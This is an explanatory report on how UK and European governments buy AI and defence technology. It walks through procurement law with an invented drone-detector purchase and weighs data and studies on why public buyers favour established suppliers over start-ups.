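# Government procurement and emerging technology: how risk aversion affects the buying of AI and defence innovation in the UK and Europe

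## How does a government buy something, and what changes when the product is new?

Public procurement is the buying of goods, services and works by public bodies under legal rules. It covers school meals and motorways as well as fighter aircraft. Elvira Uyarra, an innovation researcher at the University of Manchester writing for the Economics Observatory in 2026, puts it at around 13% of GDP across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and at about £400 billion a year in the UK. Because public bodies are spending other people's money, the rules are meant to secure value for it, treat competing firms equally and make favouritism hard to hide.

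Governments in the UK and Europe say they want more artificial intelligence and new defence technology. Much of it comes from start-ups, which are young firms with a new product and little trading history, but most of the money still goes to established suppliers. The EU defines small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) as firms with fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets, so a forty-year-old family machine shop can be an SME without being a start-up. The usual explanation for why established suppliers get most of the money is risk aversion, which means preferring a safer option even when a riskier one has a higher expected value. To judge that explanation, it helps to follow one purchase and see what a public buyer does.

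In this invented example, the UK Ministry of Defence wants software that reads the cameras and radio sensors around an air base and raises an alarm when a small drone approaches. It expects to pay £2 million over four years. One possible supplier is a start-up of fifteen people whose detector does well in the company's own tests. The start-up has two years of accounts and no public-sector customers. The ministry is the contracting authority, the public body that runs the purchase and signs the contract. The details below come from UK law, but the stages are much the same across Europe.

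### From the need to the notice

Somebody at the base reports a problem and a budget holder agrees to spend money on it. The ministry then decides what kind of thing to buy, such as extra guards, a radar or a piece of software. The start-up has no part in that decision, and if the ministry chooses a radar, the start-up is ruled out before the competition opens.

An official also estimates the contract's value, because most of the *Procurement Act 2023*, the main UK statute, applies only above certain thresholds. The *Guidance on Thresholds* (2026) lists those for 2026 and 2027, including VAT: £135,018 for goods and services bought by central government, £207,720 for those bought by councils and other sub-central bodies, £415,440 for defence and security contracts, and £5,193,000 for building works. At £2 million, the drone software is well above the defence threshold. A £300,000 trial of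 the same software would fall below it, which may partly explain why small trials are so much easier to arrange than the contracts that should follow them.

The ministry then writes the specification, which describes what the product must do. Under the Act, its requirements must be "sufficiently clear and specific", and it may not invite tenders (formal bids) until its documents give suppliers enough information to prepare them. The specification can describe a solution, such as a radar with a certain range and data format, or an outcome, such as detecting a 250-gram drone at one kilometre, at night, with no more than one false alarm a day. Specifying a solution can shut out the start-up even if its product does the job. Uyarra gives a British example of specifying an outcome. The Department for Transport set out the barriers that disabled and older passengers met when booking assistance,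 and a firm called Transreport built a service that every train company in Great Britain now uses.

Before settling the specification, the ministry may consult the market. The Welsh Government's *Procurement Act 2023 guidance* lists permitted purposes for these talks, including developing the requirements, designing the tests of bidders, finding possible suppliers and working out contract terms. The talks are optional, but a ministry that holds them must either publish a notice about them before the tender notice or explain later why it did not. They are a start-up's best chance to shape the purchase, but if they give a firm an unfair advantage that the ministry cannot otherwise remove, the ministry must exclude that firm. A start-up that has spent months teaching officials what is possible therefore risks exclusion unless they share what they learned with its rivals.

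The tender notice publicly advertises the contract. It opens either a single-stage competition that anyone may enter or a procedure in several rounds that the buyer designs. A firm with fifteen employees can miss out at this stage because it never saw the notice or had nobody free to write the bid.

### Testing the bidder, then the offer

The buyer then applies two different tests, which people often confuse. It uses selection criteria, which UK law calls conditions of participation, to check whether the bidder has the money, legal standing and technical ability to do the work. The buyer judges the offer itself on award criteria, such as price and quality, and gives each a weight.

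Under the *Guidance on Conditions of Participation* (2024), a firm that fails even one condition of participation cannot receive the contract. The buyer may not demand audited accounts from a firm that company law does not require to have them, or require insurance for the contract to be in place before award. It may ask for public-sector experience, but not for a past contract with one particular body. The start-up in the example would fail even the permitted condition. Turnover is another common obstacle. Uyarra describes a defence firm, backed by major European venture funds, that lost its place in an invitation-only tender because its turnover was too low. A firm in that position can draw on others' resources by bidding jointly with a bigger firm, naming a subcontractor or finding a guarantor. Instead of bidding, it can also work under a prime contractor, a large firm that holds the main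 contract and passes part of the work down.

If the start-up gets through, the ministry must award the contract on criteria that are "sufficiently clear, measurable and specific", and must publish their relative importance. Say quality carries 60 points and price 40. The cheapest bid gets all 40 price points, and more expensive bids get a proportionate share. The start-up bids £1.5 million and an established firm bids £2 million, so they score 40 and 30 on price. The evaluators give the start-up 42 for quality and its rival 48, so the start-up wins by 82 to 78.

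The start-up can still lose, because buyers may set a minimum score for a single question, and a bid that falls below it is out whatever its total. If the minimum for its engineers' experience of live sites is 6 out of 10 and the start-up scores 5, it is out despite its 82 points. This happens to incumbents too. Monckton Chambers' *Involve v DWP* (2026) describes how the Department for Work and Pensions disqualified its existing supplier of audio-visual services over one technical question. Evaluators had first given the answer a 7, though one of them still had doubts. The firm sued, and in August 2026 it lost.

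### Signature, renewal and the ways round a competition

The ministry tells the bidders how it assessed their offers, publishes its intention to sign, and waits at least eight working days (the "standstill") so that losing bidders can object. Then it signs the contract. Four years later it must decide whether to extend the contract, run a new competition or buy again from the same firm.

That last option is a direct award, a contract given without a competition and allowed only on listed legal grounds. The UK government's *Guidance: Direct Award* (2026) explains that one of these grounds covers additions to an existing system where changing supplier would result in incompatible goods and disproportionate technical difficulties. The supplier that won the first contract therefore has an advantage in winning the next. At worst, this leads to vendor lock-in, where the buyer depends on one supplier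 because switching would be too costly or slow.

Other grounds include exclusive rights with no reasonable alternative, extreme urgency that the buyer did not cause, and, for defence bodies, the need to keep the armed forces effective. Another ground could help the start-up, because it lets the ministry buy a prototype directly from a firm that develops it at the ministry's request. That contract can cover testing but not supply in quantity. The same limit applies to pre-commercial procurement, in which a buyer pays several competing firms to do research and development in stages. If either succeeds, the buyer has to start a new procurement to buy in quantity, unless it has another lawful route. People in defence call the move from a successful trial to a production contract "transition", and the gap before it the "valley of death".

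Buyers can also avoid a full competition by using a framework agreement. They pick one or more suppliers in advance and place orders with them later, usually after a smaller contest among those on the list. Frameworks save time but exclude suppliers who are not on them. According to the Government Commercial Agency, which sets up frameworks for public bodies, no supplier can join a traditional, closed framework after it is awarded, and it normally lasts up to four years, or eight in defence. A start-up founded too late to bid must wait for the next one or work as a subcontractor to a listed supplier. The *Procurement Act 2023* added an open version, which must reopen to bidders at least once in its first three years.

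### What a new product does to this process

Each stage assumes that the buyer already knows something, and with a new product it often doesn't.

The specification depends on the ministry being able to describe what it wants. But the ministry can't tell what rate of false alarms is achievable at an air base with gulls, helicopters and a model-aircraft club nearby until it has run a detector there. If it sets the limit too strictly, it rules out every bidder, and if it sets the limit too loosely, it buys an alarm that the guards will learn to ignore. In a multi-stage competition, the buyer can use some of what it learns along the way, because it may refine its award criteria partway through if the tender notice or its documents provided for that. It may not refine them in a way that would have let through a firm it has already turned away.

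Selection relies on a supplier's track record. A start-up has no references because nobody has bought from it, and the lack of references is partly why nobody does. Uyarra argues that a first public contract can be worth more to a firm than another research grant, since it signals credibility to investors and other customers. That is a good reason for a government to be a firm's first customer, but it gives the individual buyer, who gets none of the benefit, no reason to volunteer.

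To award the contract, evaluators have to compare the offers. The start-up's price of £1.5 million is partly a guess, because nobody knows how often the model will need retraining at this site. If the price looks abnormally low, the ministry may reject the bid after giving the firm a chance to show that it can deliver. Quality is also hard to judge. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that machine-learning models drift as conditions change and adversaries adapt, so a system that tested well can fail six months into use. The paper adds that procurement teams have historically lacked the expertise to tell a reliable model from an unreliable one, and that the ministry still buys software under a framework designed for ships, tanks and aircraft. The buyer is therefore less sure of the start-up's product than of the established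 one, even if the start-up's is no worse.

### Four risks under one name

To illustrate that uncertainty with invented numbers, suppose the established product reliably catches 70 of every 100 drones. The start-up's product has a two-in-three chance of working at the base, and catches 95 if it works and 40 if it does not, or about 77 on average. A buyer who still chooses the established product is risk-averse in the textbook sense, and might be right to be if the harm from a bad year at an air base far outweighs the benefit of a good one. But this calculation only covers drones caught, and officials who hesitate over a start-up may be worrying about any of four things.

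The product may fail, and the people who depend on it bear this risk. The remedy is assurance, which means gathering evidence before and during use that the system works as intended and within its limits.

A start-up supplier may run out of money or be bought, which could leave the ministry with working software that nobody maintains. Buyers check turnover and accounts to guard against this, but those checks do not measure whether the detector can tell a drone from a gull.

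A losing bidder may challenge the award in court. If it issues a claim during the standstill and notifies the buyer, the law automatically stops the buyer from signing. The government's *Guidance: Remedies* (2026) warns that a buyer that has already signed and then loses the case may have to pay both the winning bidder under the contract and the losing bidder in compensation. The Technology and Construction Court hears these claims. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Annual Report of the Technology and Construction Court 2024 – 2025* (2026) puts the wait at up to 12 to 18 months for most cases that go to a full trial, though 85% of the court's listed trials settled.

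In a dispute over hospital parking in Wales, for example, the incumbent, Parkingeye, scored 68% against a rival's 84%, according to Solicitors Journal's *Parkingeye v Velindre*, and sued in January 2026. Its existing contract began in 2018 and ran for five years, with an option for two more, and the health board kept extending it during the case. In *Parkingeye Limited v Velindre University NHS Trust & Anor*, the judge, Keyser (2026), held that under the new Act a court will generally need a very persuasive public interest, or an overriding private one, before it lets the buyer sign a new contract. The law firm Hempsons reports in *Lifting the automatic suspension* that the court kept the block on signing in place and thought a judgment was achievable by the end of the year.

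The law is still unsettled. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the health bodies sought permission to appeal. In November 2026 another judge refused an application under the same section of the Act, this time to a council's benefit (Hickie, 2026, *Stephen Kosmin acts for contracting authority in successfully resisting application under s.102*). The ministry would also have a better argument than a health body has over a hospital car park, since the Act names defence among the reasons to avoid delay.

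In the Involve and Parkingeye cases, the firm that sued was the incumbent. The same was true in Dublin, where the city's longtime clampers went to court after losing to a rival. Glackin (2026) reported in *Court judgment clears way for Dublin City Council to proceed* that a ruling in August let the council go ahead for the time being. Three cases are too few to show how often incumbents sue, but incumbents have a clear incentive to do so. They have income to lose, and they keep earning if the buyer extends their contract during the case. A start-up is less likely to have the money for a lawsuit. A buyer who mainly fears being sued could therefore reasonably see the newcomer as the riskier firm to choose.

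Finally, the official may get the blame, a risk that falls on a person rather than on the ministry or the base. Officials who pick a start-up that collapses have to explain it to auditors and ministers, but if they pick the familiar supplier and its software misses a drone, they can point to the supplier's record. Auditors don't count the drones that the better product would have caught. An official guarding against blame can therefore choose the option that leaves the base more exposed, and it seems odd to call that caution on the public's behalf.

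### The legal map

Since February 2025, the Procurement Act 2023 has covered both civil and defence purchases in the UK under a single statute. It replaced regulations that implemented EU directives, though Scotland keeps its own rules for devolved bodies. In the EU, three civil directives from 2014 cover public contracts, utilities and concessions, and each member state writes them into national law. A separate 2009 defence directive sets looser procedures for military equipment and sensitive security purchases. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state set all these directives aside where necessary to protect essential security interests connected with the production of or trade in arms, munitions and war material.

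## How much do governments buy from start-ups?

Few start-ups appear in the records of what European defence ministries buy, but most published figures don't measure purchases from start-ups. Governments report what they pay their largest suppliers and their small ones, and some estimate what they spend on research. The small-firm figure doesn't separate start-ups from other small firms, so if the drone start-up from the earlier example won its contract, it would raise the figure by as much as a new cleaning company with a contract of the same size.

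### The ten largest contractors

The most-quoted evidence is how much goes to a few big firms. The Brussels think tank behind Bruegel's *Reforming European defence procurement to boost military innovation and startups* (2026) used the Kiel Military Procurement Tracker, a database of defence orders, to add up what Germany, Poland and the UK ordered from each contractor between 2020 and 2025. For the US it used federal contract data. Its tables give these totals, in 2024 prices:

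| | All orders | Ten largest contractors | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | €256.3bn | €169.5bn | 66% |
| Poland | €72.6bn | €61.1bn | 84% |
| UK | €83.3bn | €64.0bn | 77% |
| US | $2,970.1bn | $1,073.7bn | 36% |

Bruegel's text gives a range of 67 to 90 percent for the three European countries. Germany is within about a point of the lower figure, but no country reaches 90 percent over the six years as a whole. The highest shares are in single years, such as 2020, when Poland's ten took 98 percent of its orders and the UK's ten took nearly 90.

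Bruegel found only two start-ups in the three European lists up to 2024. In 2023 the UK gave Anduril Industries, an American defence technology company, £17 million to explore using its command-and-control software, about 0.03 percent of the value of the UK orders listed from 2020 to 2024. In 2021 Germany ordered four armoured vehicles from the Dutch firm Defenture as a proof of concept. Three German drone makers won significant orders in 2025, so the count is already out of date. It also leaves out subcontractors, such as a start-up that sells software to BAE Systems for use in a BAE vehicle, because Bruegel assigns each order to its "main company".

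The federal government owns three of the ten companies in the German figure: Bw Bekleidungsmanagement, which supplies uniforms; BWI, which runs the armed forces' IT; and HIL, which maintains army vehicles. Together they account for €66.9 billion, more than a quarter of all German orders. Those orders don't reflect a preference for old arms companies over new ones. Excluding them, the other seven companies hold 54 percent of the remaining orders.

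Bruegel warns that the much larger American budget makes comparison with the US difficult, and the tables suggest that the US and UK data also differ in coverage. The American top ten includes Pfizer and the health insurer Humana, so the US data appear to cover health care and vaccines as well as weapons. The US total is nearly twice the country's spending on military equipment in those years, while the UK total is 60 percent of British equipment spending. Orders usually exceed payments when budgets are rising, so the UK list is probably missing many contracts, and small ones are the easiest to miss.

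As a share of equipment spending, the ten largest UK contractors come to 46 percent and the American ones, excluding Humana and Pfizer, to 62 percent. This measure is also crude, since these firms sell services too, and it does not show that the UK is the more open market. But the ranking of the two countries changes with the denominator, so it is weak evidence.

The US also has more defence start-ups to buy from. Bruegel counts 469 more there than in Europe, even with the UK and Ukraine counted as part of Europe. American buyers would therefore buy from start-ups more often than European buyers even if neither were biased.

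### Orders and payments

CSIS puts the UK defence ministry's top ten suppliers at 39 percent of its procurement budget, about half the share in Bruegel's tables. Both figures can be right, because CSIS's is a share of the money the ministry paid out in 2024/25 and Bruegel's is a share of the orders the ministry placed over six years. The 39 percent comes from the Ministry of Defence's *MOD trade, industry and contracts* (2025).

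The timing of orders alone makes a big difference to the figures. Bruegel's table shows Rolls-Royce receiving €0.1 billion of UK orders from 2020 to 2024 and €10.9 billion in 2025. Most of that increase probably comes from an eight-year contract for submarine reactors, which the ministry will pay for gradually.

The two figures also differ in the services they include and how they treat joint ventures. The ministry's payments cover housing, logistics and other services, so its top ten includes Serco, which earns much of its defence income from service families' homes, and Leidos, which runs military supply. Neither is in Bruegel's top ten. The ministry also divides its payments to joint ventures among their owners, so it counts payments to the missile maker MBDA under companies such as Airbus, while Bruegel lists MBDA as the UK's third-largest contractor.

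The ministry's figure leaves out purchases through the US government and through international bodies such as the one that manages the Typhoon fighter. The ministry spent over £215 million in 2024/25 on Apache helicopters and P-8A patrol aircraft, for which Boeing is the main supplier, and none of that counts towards Boeing's total. The 39 percent therefore somewhat understates the big firms' share. It is still the better guide to who gets the ministry's money in a given year, while Bruegel's figure better shows who wins the large new programmes.

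Spending falls quickly below the top ten suppliers. The ministry paid about 9,200 organisations in 2024/25, and 438 of them received 95 percent of the money. The rest shared about £2 billion, or roughly £230,000 each. With £1.5 million over four years, the drone start-up would receive more a year than most of them. Tussell's *Defence procurement tracker*, from a firm that analyses public spending data, reports similar concentration in 2024, when the top five suppliers received more than 34 percent of spending.

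It is unclear how much of this comes from caution. BAE Systems received 16.3 percent of the ministry's spending in 2024/25, the highest share for any supplier since the series began in 2007/08. The growth came largely from nuclear submarines, which no start-up can build, and from a future combat aircraft and munitions. Only 8 percent of BAE's contract income came from contracts it had competed for, compared with over 95 percent for Leidos. A company can become a large supplier because it faced no competition, or because it won one very large contract competitively, as Leidos did in 2015 with a £6.3 billion logistics contract.

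A competition can also close a market for years. QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, won a contract that made it the default route for engineering services at the ministry's equipment-buying arm, so a small engineering firm may well now sell to QinetiQ rather than directly to the ministry.

A growing share of UK defence contracts is awarded without a competition that start-ups could enter. According to Großwald's *UK MoD Statistics* (2026), from a defence news service, the Ministry of Defence awarded 51 percent of its new contracts without competition in 2025/26, the highest proportion since 2015/16. In 2024/25, such contracts made up 49 percent of new contracts by number and 60 percent by value. If risk aversion affected these purchases, it did so when the ministry decided what to buy and whether to hold a competition, because no evaluator compared newcomers with incumbents.

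### What reaches small firms

The Ministry of Defence spent £1.3 billion directly with SMEs in 2025/26, the latest official figure, according to its press release *Record breaking defence spending with UK industry rises above £34 billion* (2026). That was 3.8 percent of the £34.1 billion it spent with UK industry. Spending with SMEs rose by £100 million from the year before, but their share hardly changed, as *MOD regional expenditure with industry 2024/25* gives £1.2 billion out of £31.7 billion for that year. The press release presents the 2025/26 spending as a boost for smaller firms.

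SMEs win a larger share of contracts by number than by value. A minister told the UK Parliament (2026) in June that SMEs won 23 percent of new contracts in 2024/25, or 559 of 2,398. Their share was around 37 percent between 2018/19 and 2020/21. The average new SME contract was worth about £1.7 million, compared with about £10.8 million for other suppliers, according to the Ministry of Defence's provisional figures.

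Most of the defence money that reaches SMEs comes through larger suppliers. The UK government's *Departmental Small Business Procurement Targets* commits the ministry to raising direct and indirect spending together by £2.5 billion, to £7.5 billion, by May 2028. The starting point is therefore about £5 billion in 2023/24, roughly a sixth of spending with UK industry that year. The trade publication Defence Online reports the yearly steps from the ministry's SME Action Plan of July 2026:

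| | Direct | Indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | £1.48bn | £4.5bn | £5.98bn |
| 2027/28 | £2bn | £5.5bn | £7.5bn |

If the ministry hits every target, nearly three-quarters of the money will still arrive through another company, and direct spending will be about 6 percent of what the ministry spent with UK industry in 2025/26. There are reasons to doubt that it will hit them. The industry body ADS says an earlier target of 25 percent of procurement spending was never reached, and that the shortfall grew each year. The technology trade association techUK (2026) welcomed the plan but complained that only one of its commitments has a due date and none has a named owner.

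Babcock and the University of Exeter's *The Next Line of Defence* (2026) puts SMEs' share of defence expenditure at about 4 percent, counting only direct spending. The share is about four times as large when subcontracting is included, and people often confuse the two figures.

Still, the larger number may not be the one that matters to a start-up. A subcontractor gets revenue, but the prime contractor usually deals with the ministry, decides which components to use and can replace a supplier. CSIS worries that prime contractors with contracts for whole platforms may choose the AI for those platforms through subcontracting, so that AI firms never compete directly for the ministry's business. Such subcontracts would still add to the SME total.

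### Small isn't the same as new

The UK's definition of an SME is close to the EU's, and suppliers assess themselves against it. The definition doesn't cover a firm's age or whether its product is new, so the ministry's SME figures can include old firms with old products.

SME figures also leave out some start-ups. Anduril is one of the two start-ups that Bruegel found, but it had far more than 250 employees when it won its British contract, so the £17 million did not count as SME spending. A successful start-up will eventually outgrow the SME category. If the drone company wins several contracts and hires its 250th employee, the ministry's SME share falls, even though the policy has worked.

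A more useful measure would track suppliers by age and by how many public contracts they had held before. The ministry could partly do this by matching its payments to incorporation dates in the public company register, though it would have to exclude new subsidiaries of old groups. It would also need to distinguish trials from products in regular use, because spending £17 million to explore some software is a very different achievement from spending £17 million to run it across the armed forces.

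### Research and civil buying

Outside defence, the European Commission's *European Innovation Act*, a legislative proposal of September 2026, puts research and development at 0.6 percent of public procurement in the EU, against 3.5 percent in the US and 5 percent in South Korea. The EU share amounts to €17.28 billion a year. The Commission wants to raise it to 3 percent, which would be €86.4 billion.

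The gap is too large to be explained by measurement differences alone, but it partly reflects defence spending. Bruegel notes that the US spends a much larger share of its public research money on defence than European countries do, and military research contracts may account for much of the American 3.5 percent. The European figure may also miss some purchases because, according to the Commission, a substantial share of research buying falls outside the EU procurement directives, which leaves buyers with less reason to publish notices.

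The measure is also a weaker guide to buying from start-ups than it first appears, because universities and large companies win research contracts too. A hospital that buys a finished AI scheduling tool from a two-year-old company has bought something new, but the purchase adds nothing to the 0.6 percent because it includes no research. A government could reach 5 percent by paying for many prototypes, even if it then ordered the established product every time.

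One partial indicator for AI is the procurement target of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which is responsible for AI policy. Its *Small and medium-sized enterprise (SME) action plan 2025 to 2028* commits it to spending 40 percent of its procurement money with SMEs. The target has no current baseline, so it is hard to know whether 40 percent would be an improvement. It also excludes some of DSIT's largest programmes, including direct spending on broadband, because the department considers them unsuitable for small firms.

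CSIS reports that the UK has 26 suppliers on a £900 million open framework for AI that supports army decisions, and that half of the named suppliers are British SMEs. That is a far higher proportion than in defence buying generally. But a place on the framework only lets a firm compete for orders, so small firms could hold half the places and still receive only a tenth of the money.

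## Why do public buyers prefer the familiar supplier?

Eight of the Ministry of Defence's ten largest suppliers in 2024/25 had also been in its top ten a decade earlier, according to the Industrial Strategy Advisory Council, a government advisory body that Uyarra cites in her Economics Observatory article. For suppliers other than the builders of nuclear submarines, the usual explanation is that officials get little credit when a newcomer succeeds but are blamed when it fails.

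### The blame model

Suppose an incumbent's product works 95 percent of the time and is worth 10 to the public when it does. A newcomer's product is worth 25 when it works, and either product is worth nothing if it fails. On average, the incumbent's product is worth 9.5 and the newcomer's is worth 25 times its chance of working, so the public does better with the newcomer once that chance passes 38 percent.

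The official's payoffs differ from the public's. Suppose she gets +1 for a purchase that works and −2 for one that fails. An incumbent that succeeds 95 percent of the time gives her 0.95 − (2 × 0.05) = 0.85 on average. A newcomer with a chance of success *p* gives her *p* − 2(1 − *p*), which reaches 0.85 only when *p* is 95 percent. She therefore turns down every newcomer with a chance between 38 and 95 percent, although each would be a better buy for the public.

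Blame for failure affects the buyer's choice only when it is heavier for one supplier than for the other. If the penalty is the same for both, whether −2 or −200, she picks the product that is likelier to work, so the newcomer needs to match the incumbent's 95 percent chance of success. If the penalty is −10 for the newcomer's failure and −2 for the incumbent's, the newcomer needs a 98.6 percent chance. The newcomer's main problem, though, is that the buyer gets the same +1 for a product worth 25 as for one worth 10.

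In this example, at least, promising officials that they won't be punished for failures does less to encourage them to choose newcomers than giving them credit for successes. If nobody blamed the official at all for a newcomer's failure, the newcomer would still need an 85 percent chance of success for her to choose it. If she faced the original −2 for failure but got +2.5 for a newcomer's success, in line with that success's greater value, the newcomer would need about a 63 percent chance.

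The official in the model maximises her own average payoff, so she isn't risk-averse in the textbook sense. A bolder person in the same job would make the same choice. Whether government employs unusually cautious people is therefore a separate question from whether the job gives ordinary people reasons to be cautious.

### Are officials cautious people?

Some evidence suggests that government employees are more cautious than private-sector workers. Buurman, Dur and van den Bossche (2009), in *Public Sector Employees*, let respondents to a large Dutch survey choose a substantial reward, instead of asking how they felt about risk. Public employees made more cautious choices than private ones. Other researchers have found little difference between the sectors, and how people choose their own reward may not be a good guide to how they spend a ministry's money.

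Working in government doesn't seem to make people much more cautious. Lee, Wang and Tai (2026), in *Individual Risk Aversion and Public Sector Socialization*, used a German household survey to follow people from 2008 to 2018. They found that public-sector work had no effect on risk aversion after controlling for total years of work. Long-serving public employees may have become slightly more cautious, but individuals' attitudes to risk were stable over time.

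Officials might also stay with what they have because comparing the alternatives is hard. In two of the ten experiments in *Prospect Theory Goes Public*, public employees became more likely to stick with an inferior existing option as the number of better alternatives grew. Belardinelli's thesis, which describes the experiments, says the participants were 600 Italian public workers from different fields. If procurement staff behave the same way, a crowded market of start-ups could help the incumbent. Even an official who isn't afraid of new products may well renew the contract for the drone detector already installed because they can't rank eight unfamiliar ones.

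### What procurement officials chose

*What are the priorities of bureaucrats* (Tukiainen, Blesse and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test of how buyers weigh suppliers. In autumn 2020 the researchers contacted about 8,500 procurement officials, and 933 completed the survey, 403 in Finland and 530 in Germany. Each official saw six pairs of imaginary, just-awarded tenders and picked the outcome they preferred in each pair. The researchers varied the price, the promised quality, the number of bids, whether the winner was local and whether anyone had filed a legal complaint. They also varied whether the official didn't know the winner, knew and trusted it, or had had a bad experience with it. Randomising all these features let them estimate how much each one mattered on its own.

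Officials in Finland were 41 percentage points less likely to choose an outcome if they had had a bad experience with the winner than if they did not know the winner. In Germany the difference was 47 points. A trusted winner, compared with an unknown one, raised the chance by only about a fifth as much, roughly eight or nine points, which is slightly less than the effect of having two bids instead of one. A much higher price than expected reduced the chance by 27 points in Finland and 29 in Germany, while a lower price than expected brought no statistically significant gain.

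The price result resembles the blame model, since officials penalised bad surprises and gave almost no credit for good ones. The supplier result is more favourable to start-ups than the model would suggest. An unknown firm was at only a small disadvantage to a trusted one, and had a large advantage over a firm that had let the buyer down.

Tukiainen and colleagues found little sign that career worries drove these choices. Nearly all the officials had permanent jobs, and only 26 percent thought that the results of tenders mattered for their career prospects. Those 26 percent chose in much the same way as the others. The researchers think that officials may share their office's aims, but say they can't tell from their data where the preferences come from. Officials who would be ashamed of wasting public money may behave just like those who fear a reprimand, and a question about careers wouldn't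 detect the shame.

The experiment is also a limited test of how buyers treat new technology. Every hypothetical tender promised at least the quality the official expected, so officials did not have to decide whether to trust an unproven product. An unknown firm could have been a long-established company from another region. The Finnish sample was broadly representative, but only 7 percent of the German officials responded, and there are no data on German procurement staff to show whether those respondents were representative.

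### Audits and legal challenges

Officials may worry more about failing an audit than about buying a product that doesn't work. In *Distortion by Audit*, Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023) studied how audits affected public purchasing in Chile. In 2011 and 2012 the national audit office gave public bodies a secret importance score, based largely on size, and used cutoffs in that score to help decide which ones to audit. Bodies just above a cutoff were much like those just below it but were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited, so differences in what the two groups bought afterwards were probably due to the audits.

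The bodies above the cutoff moved 7 to 9 percent of their spending out of open auctions, nearly all of it into direct contracts. They justified more than half of that increase as emergencies, the excuse auditors find hardest to check. The chance that a purchase went to a supplier new to that body fell by 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points, from about 17 percent. The government was promoting auctions at the time, and the head auditors had expected audits, if anything, to increase the use of auctions.

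The cause appears to have been the auditors' checklist. On 105 contracts for which the audit office kept more detailed records, auditors made about 51 checks on each auction and 19 on each direct contract. They found about 4.5 errors per auction and 1.8 per direct contract, or roughly nine per hundred checks in both cases. Officials who ran auctions were apparently no more careless, but they had more steps to get wrong. Auctions were also twice as likely to lead to a formal investigation, at 24 percent compared with 12 percent for direct contracts.

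The researchers then surveyed 213 Chilean procurement officers about what happens to someone whose errors come to light. Fewer than a fifth thought dismissal, demotion or criminal penalties very likely, but 66 percent thought a reprimand from a supervisor very likely, and 45 percent expected damage to their career. Seventy-three percent thought having their errors discovered would be at least as bad as a 5 percent pay cut.

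That seems to contradict the Finnish and German answers about careers, but Tukiainen and colleagues asked about the results of tenders, while Gerardino and colleagues asked about errors that auditors found. An official may suffer very little when a product disappoints and a good deal when the paperwork is wrong. If so, the blame model needs changing, because officials are penalised heavily for procedural errors and not for their choice of supplier. A newcomer would lose out whenever buying from it takes extra steps, such as several rounds of negotiation or a written justification for accepting two years of accounts.

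Gerardino and colleagues tested other explanations. Audits might have left staff too busy to run auctions, but the median officer spent five hours on an audit, and under 4 percent said that delays from an audit had ever led them to use an emergency contract. Officials also had no reason to think that a recent audit made another less likely.

Small and local firms won more after the audits, while large firms' chance of winning fell by about 5 to 7 percentage points. A policy can therefore shut out newcomers while improving the SME figures.

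The Chilean system didn't cover the armed forces or large public works, and the effect had roughly halved by the second year. Audit checklists in the EU and the US also tend to be longer for auctions, so officials there may face a similar incentive to avoid them. That incentive could affect start-ups differently, though, because a direct award for a prototype is one way a British start-up can become a government supplier.

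There is much weaker evidence that fear of lawsuits explains the preference for familiar suppliers. In the Finnish and German experiment, a legal complaint made officials less likely to choose a tender, but the effect was small compared with the effects of price or a bad past experience. The researchers regard it as an upper limit, because an actual complaint should weigh more than the possibility of one. About 39 percent of the officials had handled a tender that led to litigation, yet only 9 percent named the risk of litigation as a typical source of problems. In earlier interviews, procurement staff said that litigation worried them a lot, so the worry may affect their decisions less than those interviews suggest.

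British buyers could still fear legal challenges more than buyers in Finland and Germany, which have well-functioning legal systems, because a British ministry may wait up to 18 months for judgment. The experiment also started from tenders that buyers had already run, so it couldn't detect officials who extended an old contract to avoid the risk of a challenge.

### Explanations that don't need fear

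Buyers may prefer familiar suppliers partly because running a competition takes so much work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a competition takes 60 working days whatever the contract is worth. A single £20 million contract then takes the buying team three days per million pounds, while ten £2 million contracts take thirty. A short-staffed team will bundle its purchases into contracts that only large firms can deliver. There is a hint of this in the experiment, where officials preferred four bids to one but had no significant preference for eight over four. Tukiainen and colleagues suspect this is because extra bids take work to evaluate.

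Buyers often point to paperwork. When the European Defence Fund was new, François Arbault, who ran defence industry policy at the European Commission, told a conference in Brussels that small firms "don't have the capacity to deal with the paperwork", and that the rules limited how much of it his office could remove. Tigner's *Doubts hang over NATO and EU's ability to procure quickly* reports that he had a strong reason to try, because he feared that member states would never renew the €8 billion fund if they saw in 2028 that a few big companies or countries had received most of it. For him, at least, buying too much from established firms was a political risk.

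By Tigner's account, NATO's record was worse. Its members had failed for fifteen years to reform their procurement rules in any meaningful way. They wanted to bring in small innovative firms and also to buy fast-changing cyber tools more quickly from their large existing suppliers. If the rules slow purchases from existing suppliers too, a dislike of newcomers can't be the only problem.

These accounts deserve some scepticism, since it is easier to blame the rules than to admit to being afraid of the risk. Officials' stated priorities can also differ from their choices. When Tukiainen and colleagues asked them directly, officials ranked high quality first, but in the experiment the supplier's record counted most. Still, complaints about rules are common well beyond Brussels. The Finnish and German officials named rigid regulation more often than any other problem, at 38 percent. Blesse, who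 co-wrote the study, told EconPol, a European economic research network, that the officials particularly wanted more freedom to consider past performance. That would probably hurt start-ups with no track record, although it would also make it easier to drop an incumbent that had performed badly.

Uyarra thinks the main constraint is the capacity of public bodies, meaning their skills, confidence and routines as well as their staff. She cites research on the UK which found that the practices most likely to encourage innovation, such as talking to the market early and giving suppliers useful feedback, were often the least established. Technical staff matter too, and are particularly scarce for AI. She also cites a 2026 study of road and rail building, in which the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, found that early talks with suppliers were inconsistent and price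 tended to outweigh quality. Better scoping, planning and buying could save up to £5 billion of the £19 billion the UK spends each year on this work. Road and rail building are old industries with familiar products, so buyers' weaknesses there can't be a reaction to new technology.

Budgets can also discourage trials. A trial costs money this year, while any savings come later and may go to a different department. Officials get into trouble for overspending but don't necessarily benefit from underspending, which would help to explain why unexpectedly low prices had so little effect in the experiment. In defence, the Industrial Strategy Advisory Council blames divided control of budgets, repeated demands for reassurance and a risk-averse culture.

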